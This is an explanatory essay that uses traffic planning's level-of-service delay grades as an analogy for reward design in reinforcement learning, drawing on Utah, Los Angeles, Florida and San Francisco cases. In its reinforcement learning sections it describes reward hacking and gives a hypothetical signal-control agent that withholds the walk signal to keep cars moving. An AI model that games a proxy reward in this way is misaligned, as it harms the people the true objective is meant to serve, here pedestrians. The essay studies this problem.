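# What traffic planning's use of proxy measures teaches about reward design

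## Rewards, proxies and the measurement of traffic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to make a number, called the reward, as large as possible. Reward design means choosing that number. This is hard because what people want from a machine rarely comes as a number. Road planners have had much the same difficulty for decades. They want streets that serve the people who use them, but it is easier to measure how long vehicles wait.

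In 2007 the Utah Department of Transportation (UDOT) rebuilt one of the busiest junctions in the state, where Bangerter Highway crosses 3500 South in the western suburbs of Salt Lake City. ENR's *UDOT Unveils State's First Continuous Flow Intersection* reported that about 100,000 cars a day came through and that drivers waited up to four signal cycles to get across. KSL's *Continuous Flow Intersection to be Built on Bangerter Hwy* reported during the work that UDOT was widening the site. UDOT also moved cars turning left off the highway to the far side of the cross street. That freed 11% more green time.

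The change worked by the measures UDOT was watching. A federal fact sheet, FHWA's *Bangerter Corridor, Salt Lake County, UT* (2020), reports that commuting time fell by nearly four minutes and crashes near the junction fell by 60%. UDOT then built the same layout at six more junctions. Capacity, the largest number of vehicles that can get through in an hour, rose by 20 to 50% depending on the junction.

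But by 2022 UDOT was again studying how to relieve congestion on the stretch that includes 3500 South, and it expected the highway's traffic to double within 30 years, according to KSL's *What's next for Bangerter Highway?*. ENR's *Bangerter Highway Expansion Improves Mobility in Western Salt Lake Valley* reports that engineers had also chosen the 3500 South layout for 6200 and 7000 South, farther south. Both have since become freeway-style interchanges. Traffic can also grow because more people move to an area, so this case alone cannot show that easier driving put more cars on the road, an effect researchers call induced travel.

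The clearest example of how UDOT scored its options is another Bangerter junction, 13400 South. UDOT's *Bangerter Highway at 13400 South* (2022) gave the junction an E in both the morning and evening rush. The letter is a level of service (LOS), a grade from A to F for how well traffic flows. The *SR 198 Corridor Study*, another Utah plan, explains that average delay per vehicle determines the grade at a junction with signals. Delay here means control delay, the extra time a vehicle spends because of a signal or stop sign. In UDOT's *Bangerter Highway at 9800 South* (2022), an average delay of 66 seconds earned an E for the 9800 South junction, a few miles up the highway.

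UDOT forecast that if nobody rebuilt 13400 South, 21 of its 22 turning movements would rate an F in the evening peak of 2050. The agency compared two interchange designs, which scored a C and an E for that peak, and chose the C design for its better traffic performance. Engineers later trimmed some ramps to save money and spare neighbouring property, which lowered the grade to a D. Besides delay, the study covers noise, a creek and utility lines, and UDOT shifted the road west so that no business would have to move.

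The goals that UDOT put to the public were safety, better travel times and mobility, and the removal of the highway's last at-grade junctions. They did not include accessibility, the number of destinations a person can reach within a given time or cost. When the cross street reopened in September 2025, UDOT (2025) estimated that four new interchanges would together save drivers eight minutes. The closest its announcement came to discussing access was a comment from the manager of a shopping centre, who was pleased that shoppers could get there more easily.

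A driver might save those eight minutes and still be able to reach no more places than before. Or the driver might spend them on a longer trip, because the nearest supermarket has moved out along the faster road. The average delay at the junction could be the same in both cases. Vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance vehicles cover in an area or the distance a project adds, would rise with the longer trip.

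### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

An *agent* is a program that learns by reinforcement. Suppose one controls the signal at a junction. Every few seconds it receives the *state*, a description of how many cars are queuing on each approach and which light is green. It then takes an *action*, either keeping the light as it is or changing it. The designers write a *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens next, for example by giving minus one point for every car standing still. The agent learns by adjusting its *policy*, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to increase its total reward.

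The adding up has a standard form, which Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set out along with the other basic terms. Write *s* for a state, *a* for an action and *R* for the reward function. The return *G* of one run is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 0.9 and a policy that leaves 10, then 6, then 2 cars standing. Its return over those three steps is −10 − 5.4 − 1.62, or about −17.0. Another policy changes the light sooner and leaves 12, then 3, then 1, for a return of about −15.5. The second policy does better although it looks worse at first, and a good learning method will find it. Because traffic is partly a matter of chance, the agent maximizes the *expected* return, the average over many runs.

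The agent needs a great many training runs. It makes poor choices at first, and no city would let it practise on real commuters, so engineers train it in a simulator, a program that moves simulated cars according to rules about how people drive. Highway engineers use simulators too, and UDOT ran one called VISSIM to compare the new layout at 3500 South with leaving the junction alone. The agent can learn only from what the simulator contains, so if the simulated drivers never change their route or put off a trip, it gets no experience of drivers who do. The reward function limits training just as strictly, because a consequence that neither adds nor subtracts points has no influence on the policy, even if it would be obvious to a person standing on the corner.

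### The true objective and its proxy

The *true objective* is what the designer or the public wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in its place. Designers may write a proxy by hand or have a program infer it from people's feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this feedback can be noisy and inconsistent. Karwowski and colleagues think that treating a reward function as a proxy is usually more accurate than treating it as a definition of the task.

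*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward function and the true objective. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy and worsens performance on the true objective. The reward for the signal agent above is misspecified because it subtracts a point for each stationary car but nothing for a pedestrian waiting to cross. This omission does no harm until a policy exploits it. If the agent learns to withhold the walk signal for ten minutes at a time to keep cars moving, and this leaves people at the junction worse off overall, it is hacking the reward.

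Researchers differ on whether to define reward hacking by comparison with another policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* makes no such comparison and looks for any state and action in which the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving under which the proxy and true rewards tend to rise and fall together. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's driving example, the base policy is typical human driving.

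For roads, a baseline of this kind is the more practical choice, because agencies already have one. UDOT's *Thru with Delay* (2011), about a junction with an unconventional layout, calculates road users' savings from the reduction in delay relative to a "do-nothing" scenario. But this compares the two scenarios only by delay. A project could greatly reduce delay compared with doing nothing and still leave people able to reach fewer places than they otherwise could. Only a second comparison, using the true objective, would reveal this.

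Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of an *unhackable* proxy, which is one where raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose partly at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only when one of the two is constant, and a constant reward gives an agent nothing to learn from. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by leaving out a few terms, or by ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, is usually still hackable. The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist, but not how likely a particular agent, with a limited set of actions, is to find it.

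### Goodhart's law

Economists met the problem in monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, calls the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. Statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Charles Goodhart recalled that some weakening was no surprise after an oil shock and a property crash, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart therefore proposed a law, meant as a throwaway joke, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

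Goodhart's law is best known in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits this 1997 paraphrase to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and adds that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem before Goodhart did. Later writers have split the law into several variants with different causes.

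In reinforcement learning, Goodhart's law describes how the true objective first improves as an agent gets better at maximizing the proxy, then levels off, then declines. Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically, and a road junction gives a rough illustration. When a signal is badly timed, planners can cut delay in many ways without hurting anyone. Once it is well timed, any further cut has to take away from something else, such as the time a slow walker gets to cross. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the score does not reveal the harm.

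Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small artificial worlds made of grids, trees and random networks. They paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them and optimized the proxies harder and harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. These were toy problems, and the share would differ elsewhere, but "law" is too strong a word for the pattern, since many imperfect proxies can be optimized hard without making the true reward fall.

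### The road agency as an optimizer

An optimizer, loosely, is anything that repeatedly chooses among actions to improve a score. A road agency has the parts of an optimizer. Its measure is delay, reported as level of service (LOS), and it also has a threshold. The 13400 South study separates junctions at "LOS D or better" from the one that got an E, and UDOT accepted a drop from C to D in its own design to save money, so D seems to have been the pass mark there.

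An agency has few permitted actions, all of them familiar. It can add lanes, replace a junction with an interchange, or retime the signals, as UDOT did when it removed two left-turn phases from a signal's cycle so that more traffic could move. For new buildings, a developer's consultants grade the junctions near the site and recommend remedies, as Hales Engineering's *Beltway West Traffic Impact Study* (2019) did for a project in Taylorsville, Utah. Depending on local law, the authorities can then charge the developer for the remedies or refuse the project.

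Most importantly, planners make these decisions repeatedly. On Bangerter Highway, UDOT measured congestion, forecast more of it, simulated some remedies, built one, and some years later began again with changed traffic. In reinforcement learning terms, the counts and forecasts are the state, and the policy is the mix of manuals and professional habit that planners follow when they respond to a bad grade with a bigger road. If the comparison holds, Goodhart's law implies that early efforts to cut delay should benefit people, but that beyond some point further efforts should start to harm them in ways the grade doesn't measure.

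A traffic agency only partly resembles a learning agent. It must balance the competing demands of laws, budgets and voters, and it may accept a level-of-service grade of D where a learning agent would keep trying to increase its reward. Judging how far the likeness holds requires evidence from both real roads and agents trained on simulated ones.

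## How delay at a junction becomes a letter grade

The letters that UDOT gave its junctions come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a handbook that American traffic engineers have used since 1950. The first edition had no letters. According to Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service*, O. K. Normann, the federal engineer behind much of that edition, set out to estimate how many vehicles a road could carry. The manual defined a road's "possible capacity" as the most vehicles that could pass in an hour under real conditions, and its "practical capacity" as the most that could pass before crowding caused drivers unreasonable delay, hazard or loss of freedom to manoeuvre.

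The manual's committee later decided that a road should have a single capacity, with a separate rating for how well it served drivers. In early 1963 it voted to add "level of service" without agreeing on how the idea would work. Five staff members of the federal Bureau of Public Roads then drew up the grades, with freeways in mind. E stood for the old "possible capacity" and C for "practical capacity". B was practical capacity in rural areas, and D was the heaviest traffic that engineers saw California freeways sustain from day to day. They added A because the chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike wanted a higher standard for drivers paying a toll. F was an afterthought, a catch-all for traffic that had broken down. In Kittelson's account, engineers arrived at the scale by arguing with one another and did not use a survey of drivers.

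Engineers hoped to grade much more than delay. In *Highway Capacity*, Keese, Pinnell and Drew (1965) listed speed and travel time, interruptions, freedom to manoeuvre, safety, comfort and convenience, and the cost of running a vehicle. They admitted the "obvious weakness" that nobody had yet linked most of the qualitative factors to traffic volume. Engineers could therefore calculate only a small part of what they considered good service for a driver.

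### From full greens to seconds of delay

For signals, the 1965 edition used the *load factor*, the share of green lights in the busiest hour that traffic used fully. A 90-second cycle gives 40 greens in an hour, so a load factor of 0.3 means 12 of them were full. The City of Los Angeles' *Signalized Intersection Capacity Data* (1970), part of the city's street design manual, explains that the load factor was suitable because drivers can see it and read it as congestion. But it does not measure how long anyone waits. Traffic can fill the same share of greens at two junctions while drivers at the one with longer reds wait twice as long.

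The 1985 edition replaced the load factor with stopped delay, the time a vehicle spends standing still. The 1997 update replaced stopped delay with control delay, according to *Field Measurement of Signalized Intersection Delay for 1997 Update*. Control delay also includes the time a driver loses in slowing down, moving up in the queue and getting back to speed, as Town of Babylon's *Level of Service Definitions* explains. The same junction therefore has more seconds of control delay than of stopped delay, and the limits for each grade are higher.

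| Grade | Load factor (1965 edition) | Stopped delay, seconds (1994 update) | Control delay, seconds (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | up to 5 | up to 10 |
| B | up to 0.1 | over 5 to 15 | over 10 to 20 |
| C | up to 0.3 | over 15 to 25 | over 20 to 35 |
| D | up to 0.7 | over 25 to 40 | over 35 to 55 |
| E | up to 1.0 | over 40 to 60 | over 55 to 80 |
| F | no figure | over 60 | over 80 |

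The 1994 figures come from *LOS Designation in the Highway Capacity Manual (1994)*. The current ones come from *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, a summary by the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP). The manual's seventh edition, published in 2022, is still the latest. The manual's committee approved some new draft chapters in 2024, but McTrans Center's *Highway Capacity Manual* lists only chapters on freeway merging and weaving, so the method for signals has not changed.

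### Working out the grade

Engineers can measure delay at an existing junction, but they have to calculate it to grade a future one. The calculation adds *uniform delay*, the wait that would occur if vehicles arrived at even intervals, and *incremental delay*, the extra wait caused by uneven arrivals.

For example, 720 vehicles an hour might arrive on one approach to a junction, where the signal repeats every 90 seconds and gives that approach 40 seconds of green. Its saturation flow, the rate at which a queue would leave if the light stayed green, is 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. So 20 vehicles can leave on each green, and with 40 greens an hour, the capacity is 800 vehicles an hour.

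At an even spacing, one vehicle arrives every five seconds, and ten of them queue up during the 50 seconds of red. When the light turns green, the queue loses a vehicle every two seconds but still gains one every five, so it takes about 33 seconds to clear. Over those 83 seconds the queue averages five vehicles, which makes about 417 vehicle-seconds of waiting. Eighteen vehicles arrive in each cycle, so the average is 23.1 seconds each. In general form,

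d₁ = 0.5C(1 − g/C)² / (1 − Xg/C)

where *C* is the length of the cycle, *g* is the green time and *X* is the ratio of traffic to capacity, here 0.9. In this formula X cannot go above 1.

Real traffic comes in bunches. A cycle that happens to bring 23 vehicles leaves three of them to sit through another red, and they then take up room on the next green. The formula for incremental delay is

d₂ = 900T[(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X/(cT))]

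where *c* is the capacity and *T* is the length of the period in hours, usually a quarter of an hour. This version assumes a signal with fixed timings, no coordination with its neighbours and no queue left over from earlier. It gives 15.1 seconds at 720 vehicles an hour. The total, 38.3 seconds, is a D.

If arrivals rise to 800 vehicles an hour, which is only 20 more in the quarter-hour, uniform delay hardly changes, rising to 25.0 seconds. Incremental delay more than doubles, to 31.8 seconds, because every green is now full on average, leaving no spare green time to clear a leftover queue. The total is 56.8 seconds, which is graded E. An 11% increase in traffic has increased drivers' total waiting time by about 65%.

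| Vehicles per hour | Traffic ÷ capacity | Average delay, seconds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 20.1 | C |
| 560 | 0.70 | 25.2 | C |
| 640 | 0.80 | 29.8 | C |
| 720 | 0.90 | 38.3 | D |
| 794 | 0.99 | 54.9 | D |
| 795 | 0.99 | 55.2 | E |
| 800 | 1.00 | 56.8 | E |
| 801 | 1.00 | 57.1 | F |

If the approach had been carrying 400 vehicles, the same 80 would have added only about two seconds of delay, and the grade would have stayed at C. A new block of flats can therefore look harmless at a quiet junction and damaging at a busy one, even if it adds the same number of cars.

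Near capacity, one more vehicle an hour can change the grade. The approach gets a D at 794 vehicles an hour, an E at 795 and an F at 801. Drivers wait only two seconds longer at 801 than at 795, but the method gives an F to any approach with more traffic than capacity, however short the delay. *Intersection level service and performance discrepancies* discusses engineers' unease about junctions that get an F for this reason when their estimated delay is low. The choice of period also affects the grade. If 800 vehicles an hour kept arriving for a full hour, and the engineer set T to 1, the average delay would be about 89 seconds and the grade would be F.

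Converting seconds of delay into letter grades also discards information. A scheme that cut the average wait from 54 seconds to 36 would leave the grade at D, while one that cut it from 56 to 54 would raise the grade from E to D. An agency that wants a grade of at least D has a reason to prefer the second scheme, although the first saves the average driver nine times as much time.

### What the calculation leaves out

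The formulas need the signal timings, the saturation flow, the number of vehicles and the length of the period. They do not need the number of people in each vehicle. Suppose that 20 cars, each with only a driver, reach a junction at about the same time as a bus on the cross street with 50 people aboard. If the signal favours the cars, they wait 10 seconds each and the bus waits 60. The average is 12.4 seconds per vehicle, a B. If the signal lets the bus go early, the cars wait 25 seconds and the bus 10, and the average rises to 24.3 seconds, a C. The average per person, meanwhile, falls from 45.7 seconds to 14.3. The grade gets worse although the typical traveller gets through far sooner. (Some researchers who train signal-control agents count people for this reason.)

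A bus can add more to the calculated delay than a car does. NCHRP's simplified method counts each heavy vehicle as two cars, and the full method further reduces capacity for buses that stop near the junction and block a lane. Both corrections are sensible if the aim is to predict how many vehicles will get through. But neither considers how many people a bus carries, so a bus that replaces 40 cars is still treated as a larger obstruction than a car, and its only benefit in the calculation is the removal of those 40 cars.

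Pedestrians affect the grade by delaying cars, but their own wait has no effect on it. Because drivers turning right have to wait for people crossing, NCHRP's method counts each right-turning car as 1.2 cars going straight ahead where fewer than 200 pedestrians an hour cross, and as 2.1 where 800 or more do. A busy crossing can therefore reduce the flow of cars out of a right-turn lane by 43%, which increases their delay and can lower the grade.

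The grades also leave out trip length. Someone who drives two miles to work at 30 miles an hour, with a 45-second wait at one signal, gets there in under five minutes but passes through a junction graded D. Someone who drives 15 miles at 45 miles an hour, with a 15-second wait at each of three signals, takes nearly 21 minutes but passes only through junctions graded B. Judged by the grades alone, the longer commute looks better served.

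Delay can also move to the next junction. If engineers widen a junction so that 900 vehicles an hour get through, and the next signal can handle only 800, a queue of 25 vehicles will build up at that signal in 15 minutes. The widened junction still gets its better grade. The County of Monterey warned that the method in the 2010 edition of the manual ignored congestion downstream and turning lanes that overflow into the through lanes. The current edition has corrections for a blocked road ahead, which let the blockage worsen the grade of the junction behind it, but they don't lower a junction's grade for the queue it sends to the next one.

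### Grades for people outside cars

Engineers have tried to fill some of these gaps with *multimodal* level of service, which grades a street separately for drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. The main American version comes from research published in the National Academies' *Multimodal Level of Service Analysis for Urban Streets*. According to CMAP's *New report investigates multimodal level of service on urban streets*, the researchers filmed typical streets from the viewpoint of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, then asked 145 people in four urban areas to rate the service shown in the clips. They used the ratings to build statistical models that predict how satisfied an average person would be with a given street.

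Video could not convey what it is like to depend on a bus, so the researchers relied mainly on evidence of how passenger numbers respond to service, according to Hillsborough MPO's *Tools for Evaluating Level & Quality of Service for All Modes* (2017), a review for the planning agency of the Tampa area in Florida. The bus grade depends mostly on how often buses come, how long the ride seems and how pleasant it is to walk to the stop. The 2010 edition of the manual added these methods, and the 2022 edition revised the method for pedestrians at signals to cover, for instance, crossings that people make in two stages.

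These grades are closer to what travellers care about, but they are also proxies and can be badly wrong. The Florida method that Hillsborough MPO was using gave cyclists a C on any road with a five-foot paved shoulder, regardless of the speed or number of vehicles. Yet when state officials watched streets with an ordinary painted bike lane, more than 80% of cyclists were riding on the sidewalk. Hillsborough MPO also cites a review by Herbie Huff and Robin Liggett of the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that the national pedestrian grade at junctions depends most on how many lanes people have to cross and less on how long they wait. The signal agent imagined earlier, which withheld the walk light, might therefore lower this grade only a little.

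If widening a road would raise the drivers' grade from E to C but lower the pedestrians' from B to D, someone still has to decide whether to widen it, because the models don't specify how to weigh the four grades against each other.

Agencies have taken up the broader grades unevenly. In a survey for the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), 40 agencies said they used level of service in traffic engineering studies and 39 in designing junctions or roads, but only 22 used it for multimodal evaluation. Those 22 may include agencies that do not use the national multimodal method. One obstacle is the cost of collecting the large amount of data the method needs about each street. Hillsborough MPO describes a simpler alternative for cyclists, *level of traffic stress*, which rates streets from 1, where most children could cope, to 4, which only the most fearless riders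 will tolerate. The rating depends largely on the speed and volume of traffic, the number of lanes, parking, and whether cyclists have a separate lane.

### Why engineers keep using delay

Vehicle delay has lasted partly because it solved real problems. According to the National Academies' *Theory and Models*, a study of junctions with stop signs on every approach, stopped delay improved on the load factor because observers could measure it directly in the street and it matched what motorists experience. From 1994 the manual also used delay for stop signs, which let planners compare a stop sign with a signal at the same place. Delay also tracks more than lost time, and the City of SeaTac, in Washington State, describes it as a stand-in for drivers' discomfort and fuel consumption.

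The letters are useful to people who are not engineers. FHWA points out that decision-makers readily recognize an F as a sign of poor traffic operations, and 34 agencies in the 2025 survey used level of service to explain a project's impact to the public. Drivers, however, may not recognize all six grades. The research review for the multimodal study found that several researchers had concluded that drivers do not perceive six levels, and some had proposed as few as three.

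The claim that delay is observable is also weaker than it was in 1985. An observer can count stationary cars, but control delay includes the time lost in slowing down and speeding up, which the observer usually has to estimate. Many of the grades that matter most are forecasts. In Washington State, City of Sumner (2025) used traffic software to grade the city's junctions for 2044 against a standard of D. Nobody can measure those delays yet, and near capacity a small error in the traffic forecast can change the grade. On the approach in the worked example, a forecast of 780 vehicles an hour gives a delay of 51 seconds and a D. If traffic turned out to be 3% heavier, the grade would be F.

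## What agencies built and blocked to keep the grade

Before a city approves a new building, the developer's consultants often have to write a traffic impact study that forecasts the grades of nearby junctions. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Transportation Impact Study Guidelines* (2016) detail the steps.

### The traffic impact study

Los Angeles required a full traffic study of any project likely to add 43 or more vehicle trips in the morning or evening peak hour. A project adding 25 to 42 trips needed a shorter memorandum only if the junctions next to it were already graded E or F.

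The consultant first forecasts trips, usually from the *Trip Generation Manual*, in which the Institute of Transportation Engineers reports traffic counts for 172 kinds of land use. *Phantom trips* (Millard-Ball, 2015) cites the manual's rate for a 24-hour convenience market, about 738 weekday trips per 1,000 square feet. At that rate, the forecast for a 10,000-square-foot shop would be about 7,380 trips a weekday. The consultant may then subtract some trips. LADOT's *Traffic Study Policies and Procedures* (2013) allowed a reduction of up to 25% for a building beside a rail station.

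Next, the consultant assigns the trips to nearby junctions, on top of existing traffic, expected growth and the traffic from other planned projects. The study compares how each junction would perform with and without the new building. For developments, Los Angeles based the grade on the ratio of traffic to capacity rather than seconds of delay. A project had a "significant" impact if it raised that ratio by at least 0.04 at a junction that would end up with a C, 0.02 at a D or 0.01 at an E. If the busiest lanes of a junction can handle 1,500 vehicles an hour, those limits are 60, 30 and 15 vehicles an hour. A building that adds 40 cars to those lanes in the peak hour would therefore have a significant impact if the junction ended up with a D, but not if it ended up with a C.

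If the project fails, the developer has to offer a remedy, such as a new turning lane, a signal, a payment towards the city's roadworks, or a programme to persuade tenants to drive less. By 2013 LADOT was steering developers towards such programmes. Widening the road is the most direct way to restore the grade, at least until drivers respond to the extra room, but it also makes the road take longer to cross on foot, which the grade doesn't measure. Someone walking at 3.5 feet a second needs over three more seconds to cross an extra 12-foot lane.

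For *Assessing Transportation Impacts Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Rather Than Level of Service*, Volker, Lee and Fitch (2020) collected environmental reports for 153 residential, office and retail projects in Los Angeles from 2001 to 2016. They identified 96 that would have passed a test based on miles driven. All 96 had gone through a detailed traffic analysis, and the city required 62 of them to provide remedies such as through lanes, signals or programmes to reduce driving. The count combines these remedies, so it can't be used to tell how many of the 62 projects widened a road.

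The trip forecasts can also be too high. Millard-Ball applied the manual's rates to all the homes and most of the commercial floor space in the United States and got 55% more trips than a national household survey implied, probably because the manual's surveys cover an unrepresentative sample of buildings. Matching the manual's categories to national data took some guesswork, but Millard-Ball chose a low rate when it was unclear which one to use.

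Millard-Ball's second criticism, which would apply even if the counts were perfect, is that most trips to a new building are not new. A household that starts using a new supermarket, for example, stops driving to its old one. A study that treats every trip as an addition will overestimate how much road the area needs, and can lead agencies to overcharge developers. Washington State's transportation department charged smaller projects in Snohomish County $36 for each daily trip. If its forecasts were 55% too high, a building that attracted 100 trips a day would owe $5,580 instead of $3,600.

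### From a description to a constraint

Cities made the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s grades binding by adopting a minimum. The manual itself defines an E but doesn't forbid one. According to SBCTA's *Recommended Traffic Impact Analysis* (2021), many local governments in San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles, wrote a minimum into their general plans, so it applies whenever officials have discretion to approve or refuse a project. The City of Santa Ana used D as its standard but accepted an E in areas it had marked for major development. Another California city's municipal code (eCode360, 2016) contains the same limits of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 that Los Angeles used to decide whether an impact was significant, but under the code a project "shall satisfy" them.

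The grades also mattered under state environmental law. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental harm and reduce it where feasible. Until California changed the rules, agencies could count a worse grade as such a harm. They could still approve the project if no remedy was feasible, but first they had to write a full environmental report, which opponents could challenge in court.

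In reward design terms, a minimum grade is a constraint, so it rules out some actions no matter how much good they might do. If a project adds the one second of delay that turns a D into an E, a reward for low delay would barely change, but a minimum grade of D can stop the project.

A minimum grade also makes the outcome depend on who builds first. The approach in the worked example has a capacity of 800 cars an hour and now carries 720. Suppose three developers each plan a building that will add 30. The first building brings the total to 750 and the second to 780, both still a D. The third brings it to 810, an F, so its developer has to pay for a remedy or give up, although all three buildings add the same number of cars.

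### Why infill fails where the urban edge passes

Infill is new building on unused or underused land in an already developed area. The roads there tend to be busy, so infill projects are often in the third developer's position. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 flats in a town centre and 100 homes of the same size at the urban edge generate the same traffic. Each development produces 600 car trips a day, with 60 in the peak hour, split evenly among three routes. In the centre, one route goes through the approach from the worked example, which now carries 780 vehicles an hour. At the edge, all three routes go through identical approaches that carry only 400. The grade of the approach stands for that of the whole junction.

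| | Flats in the centre | Homes at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic at the busiest junction, vehicles per hour | 780, rising to 800 | 400, rising to 420 |
| Average delay, seconds | 51, rising to 57 | 20.1, rising to 20.6 |
| Grade | D, falling to E | C, unchanged |
| Average length of a car trip, miles | 4 | 10 |
| Total driving, miles per day | 2,400 | 6,000 |

The flats fail and the homes at the edge pass, although people at the edge drive two and a half times as far. Ten miles is close to the American average of 9.7 that Millard-Ball reports for 2009. In reality, people in the centre would probably also make fewer trips by car, which would widen the gap. The longer trips from the edge reach other junctions and freeways, but the study may not count them there. Los Angeles County's congestion programme required analysis of a monitored junction only if a project added at least 50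 peak-hour trips there, and of a freeway only if it added at least 150, so twenty extra cars on each route would not have triggered an analysis.

The developer in the centre could keep the D by cutting the block to 70 flats, which would add 14 cars and bring the approach to 794. If the other 30 households bought homes at the edge, they would drive 1,080 more miles a day than from the centre. If the true objective includes less driving, this would be a small case of reward hacking, because the developer would keep the grade while traffic across the town increased. Whether those households would move to the edge is an empirical question. Millard-Ball cites work by Reid Ewing and colleagues describing how, after a city scales a project back, demand can resurface elsewhere, often at lower density and with more traffic.

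The arithmetic shows that the test is biased against infill, but not how much building it moved. In its *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, California's Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation blames level of service for sprawl, wider roads and costly burdens on "last-in infill development". The office was promoting the replacement measure when it wrote this, and it did not estimate how large these effects were. Volker and colleagues studied only projects that reached an environmental report, so their sample misses developers who avoided a congested junction by buying land elsewhere. Traffic grades were the sole significant impact requiring a full report in only four of their projects. Cheap land, zoning and a preference for houses with gardens also push building outward. Researchers would have to compare similar places with and without a minimum grade to isolate its effect.

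### Florida's concurrency rule

Florida came close to testing a binding grade statewide. Its Growth Management Act of 1985 introduced *concurrency*, the principle that public facilities, including roads, water, sewers and drainage, must be ready when new development needs them. Each local government set a level-of-service standard, and if a development would push a road below it, officials could not issue a permit unless an exception applied. By 2010, the statute required the necessary roads to be finished or under construction within three years of the building permit (Florida Senate, *Concurrency*, 2010).

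Developers looked for roads with spare capacity. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2011) concluded that strict application of transportation concurrency had sent them to undeveloped areas, and that it could cause sprawl and discourage building in cities. In the statute itself, the Legislature found that the "unintended result" of concurrency was often to discourage urban infill, which conflicted with the state's own planning goals. An earlier version of the statute on the Florida Senate website has the same finding. The state had been pursuing concurrency while also trying to limit sprawl. Its planning agency rejected most of the first local plans submitted under the 1985 act for doing too little to limit sprawl, according to the Mercatus Center's *Land Use Planning*.

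One of the exceptions favoured low density. A local government could ignore a development's traffic if it was no more than 1% of the road's maximum volume and total traffic stayed within 110% of that maximum. A single house on an existing lot counted as trivial however overloaded the road was, except on some hurricane evacuation routes. A hundred owners could therefore each get a permit to build one house on a road where a block of 100 flats could not get one.

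The Legislature loosened the rule in stages. From 1992 it let local governments average the standard over a whole district instead of applying it road by road. Later it let them exempt some urban areas, or take ten years or more to clear a backlog of roadworks. Planetizen's *Transportation Concurrency and Sprawl* reports that even Tom Pelham, head of the state planning agency and a longtime supporter of growth controls, publicly backed limiting the rule in metropolitan areas.

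In 2011 the state made concurrency optional for roads, parks and schools but kept it mandatory for sewers, solid waste, drainage and drinking water. The House passed the change, the Community Planning Act, by 87 votes to 31 on May 6, and it took effect when the governor approved it on June 2. Local concurrency rules stayed in force unless a local government amended its plan to remove them, so The Observer News' *Developers favored as congestion worsens* (2015) overstated the change when it said developers would no longer have to improve roads before building. Where the rules remained, a developer had to pay a proportionate share of the cost of new roads, but not for shortfalls that existed before the application.

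Florida's findings are somewhat credible because the Legislature was criticizing its own rule. But they are a political judgment, and the House analysis has no figures for how many homes moved outward. Legislators also had another motive. Stroud (2019), a Florida land-use lawyer, writes that they first justified the 2009–2011 rollback as a response to the economic downturn, and sees an ideological objection to growth controls behind it. The 2010 statute required a study of how the exempted urban areas affected congestion and density, but the study was not due until February 2015, nearly four years after the mandate ended.

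### The San Francisco bicycle plan

In California the grades also affected changes to the streets. For bus, rail and bicycle projects, LADOT recommended the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s measure of delay per vehicle, and suggested that a simulation of bus travel times and other effects might also be necessary. Measuring delay captures how a bicycle lane that replaces a car lane slows vehicles at each junction, but planners have to consider the safety of the people cycling in it separately.

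San Francisco's bicycle plan is the best-known case, but it is often simplified. The city lost in court because it had adopted the plan without an environmental review, not because a junction had failed its grade. Rob Anderson and two local groups sued over the missing review in July 2005. District 5 Diary's *Court injunction against the Bicycle Plan* (2006), which gives the plaintiffs' side, records that a judge issued a preliminary injunction on June 20, 2006. In November, another ruling required a full review under CEQA. The plaintiffs' leaders said they had nothing against bicycles and wanted due process, according to Dawid (2006) in *Environmental Law Halts Bike Plan In San Francisco*.

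In its review, San Francisco regarded grades A to D as satisfactory and E and F as unsatisfactory, and its staff examined 61 junctions. The draft report ran to 1,353 pages and cost about $1 million, according to Streetsblog NYC's *SF Responds to Bike Injunction With 1m 1353 Page Enviro Review* (2008). The San Francisco Planning Department's *Final Environmental Impact Report San Francisco Bicycle Plan* (2009) lists 22 junctions where the preferred plan might cause "significant and unavoidable" harm to traffic, mostly in the evening peak and in some cases only by 2025. It also lists slower buses on several routes and lost loading space, which would be harms under almost any measure.

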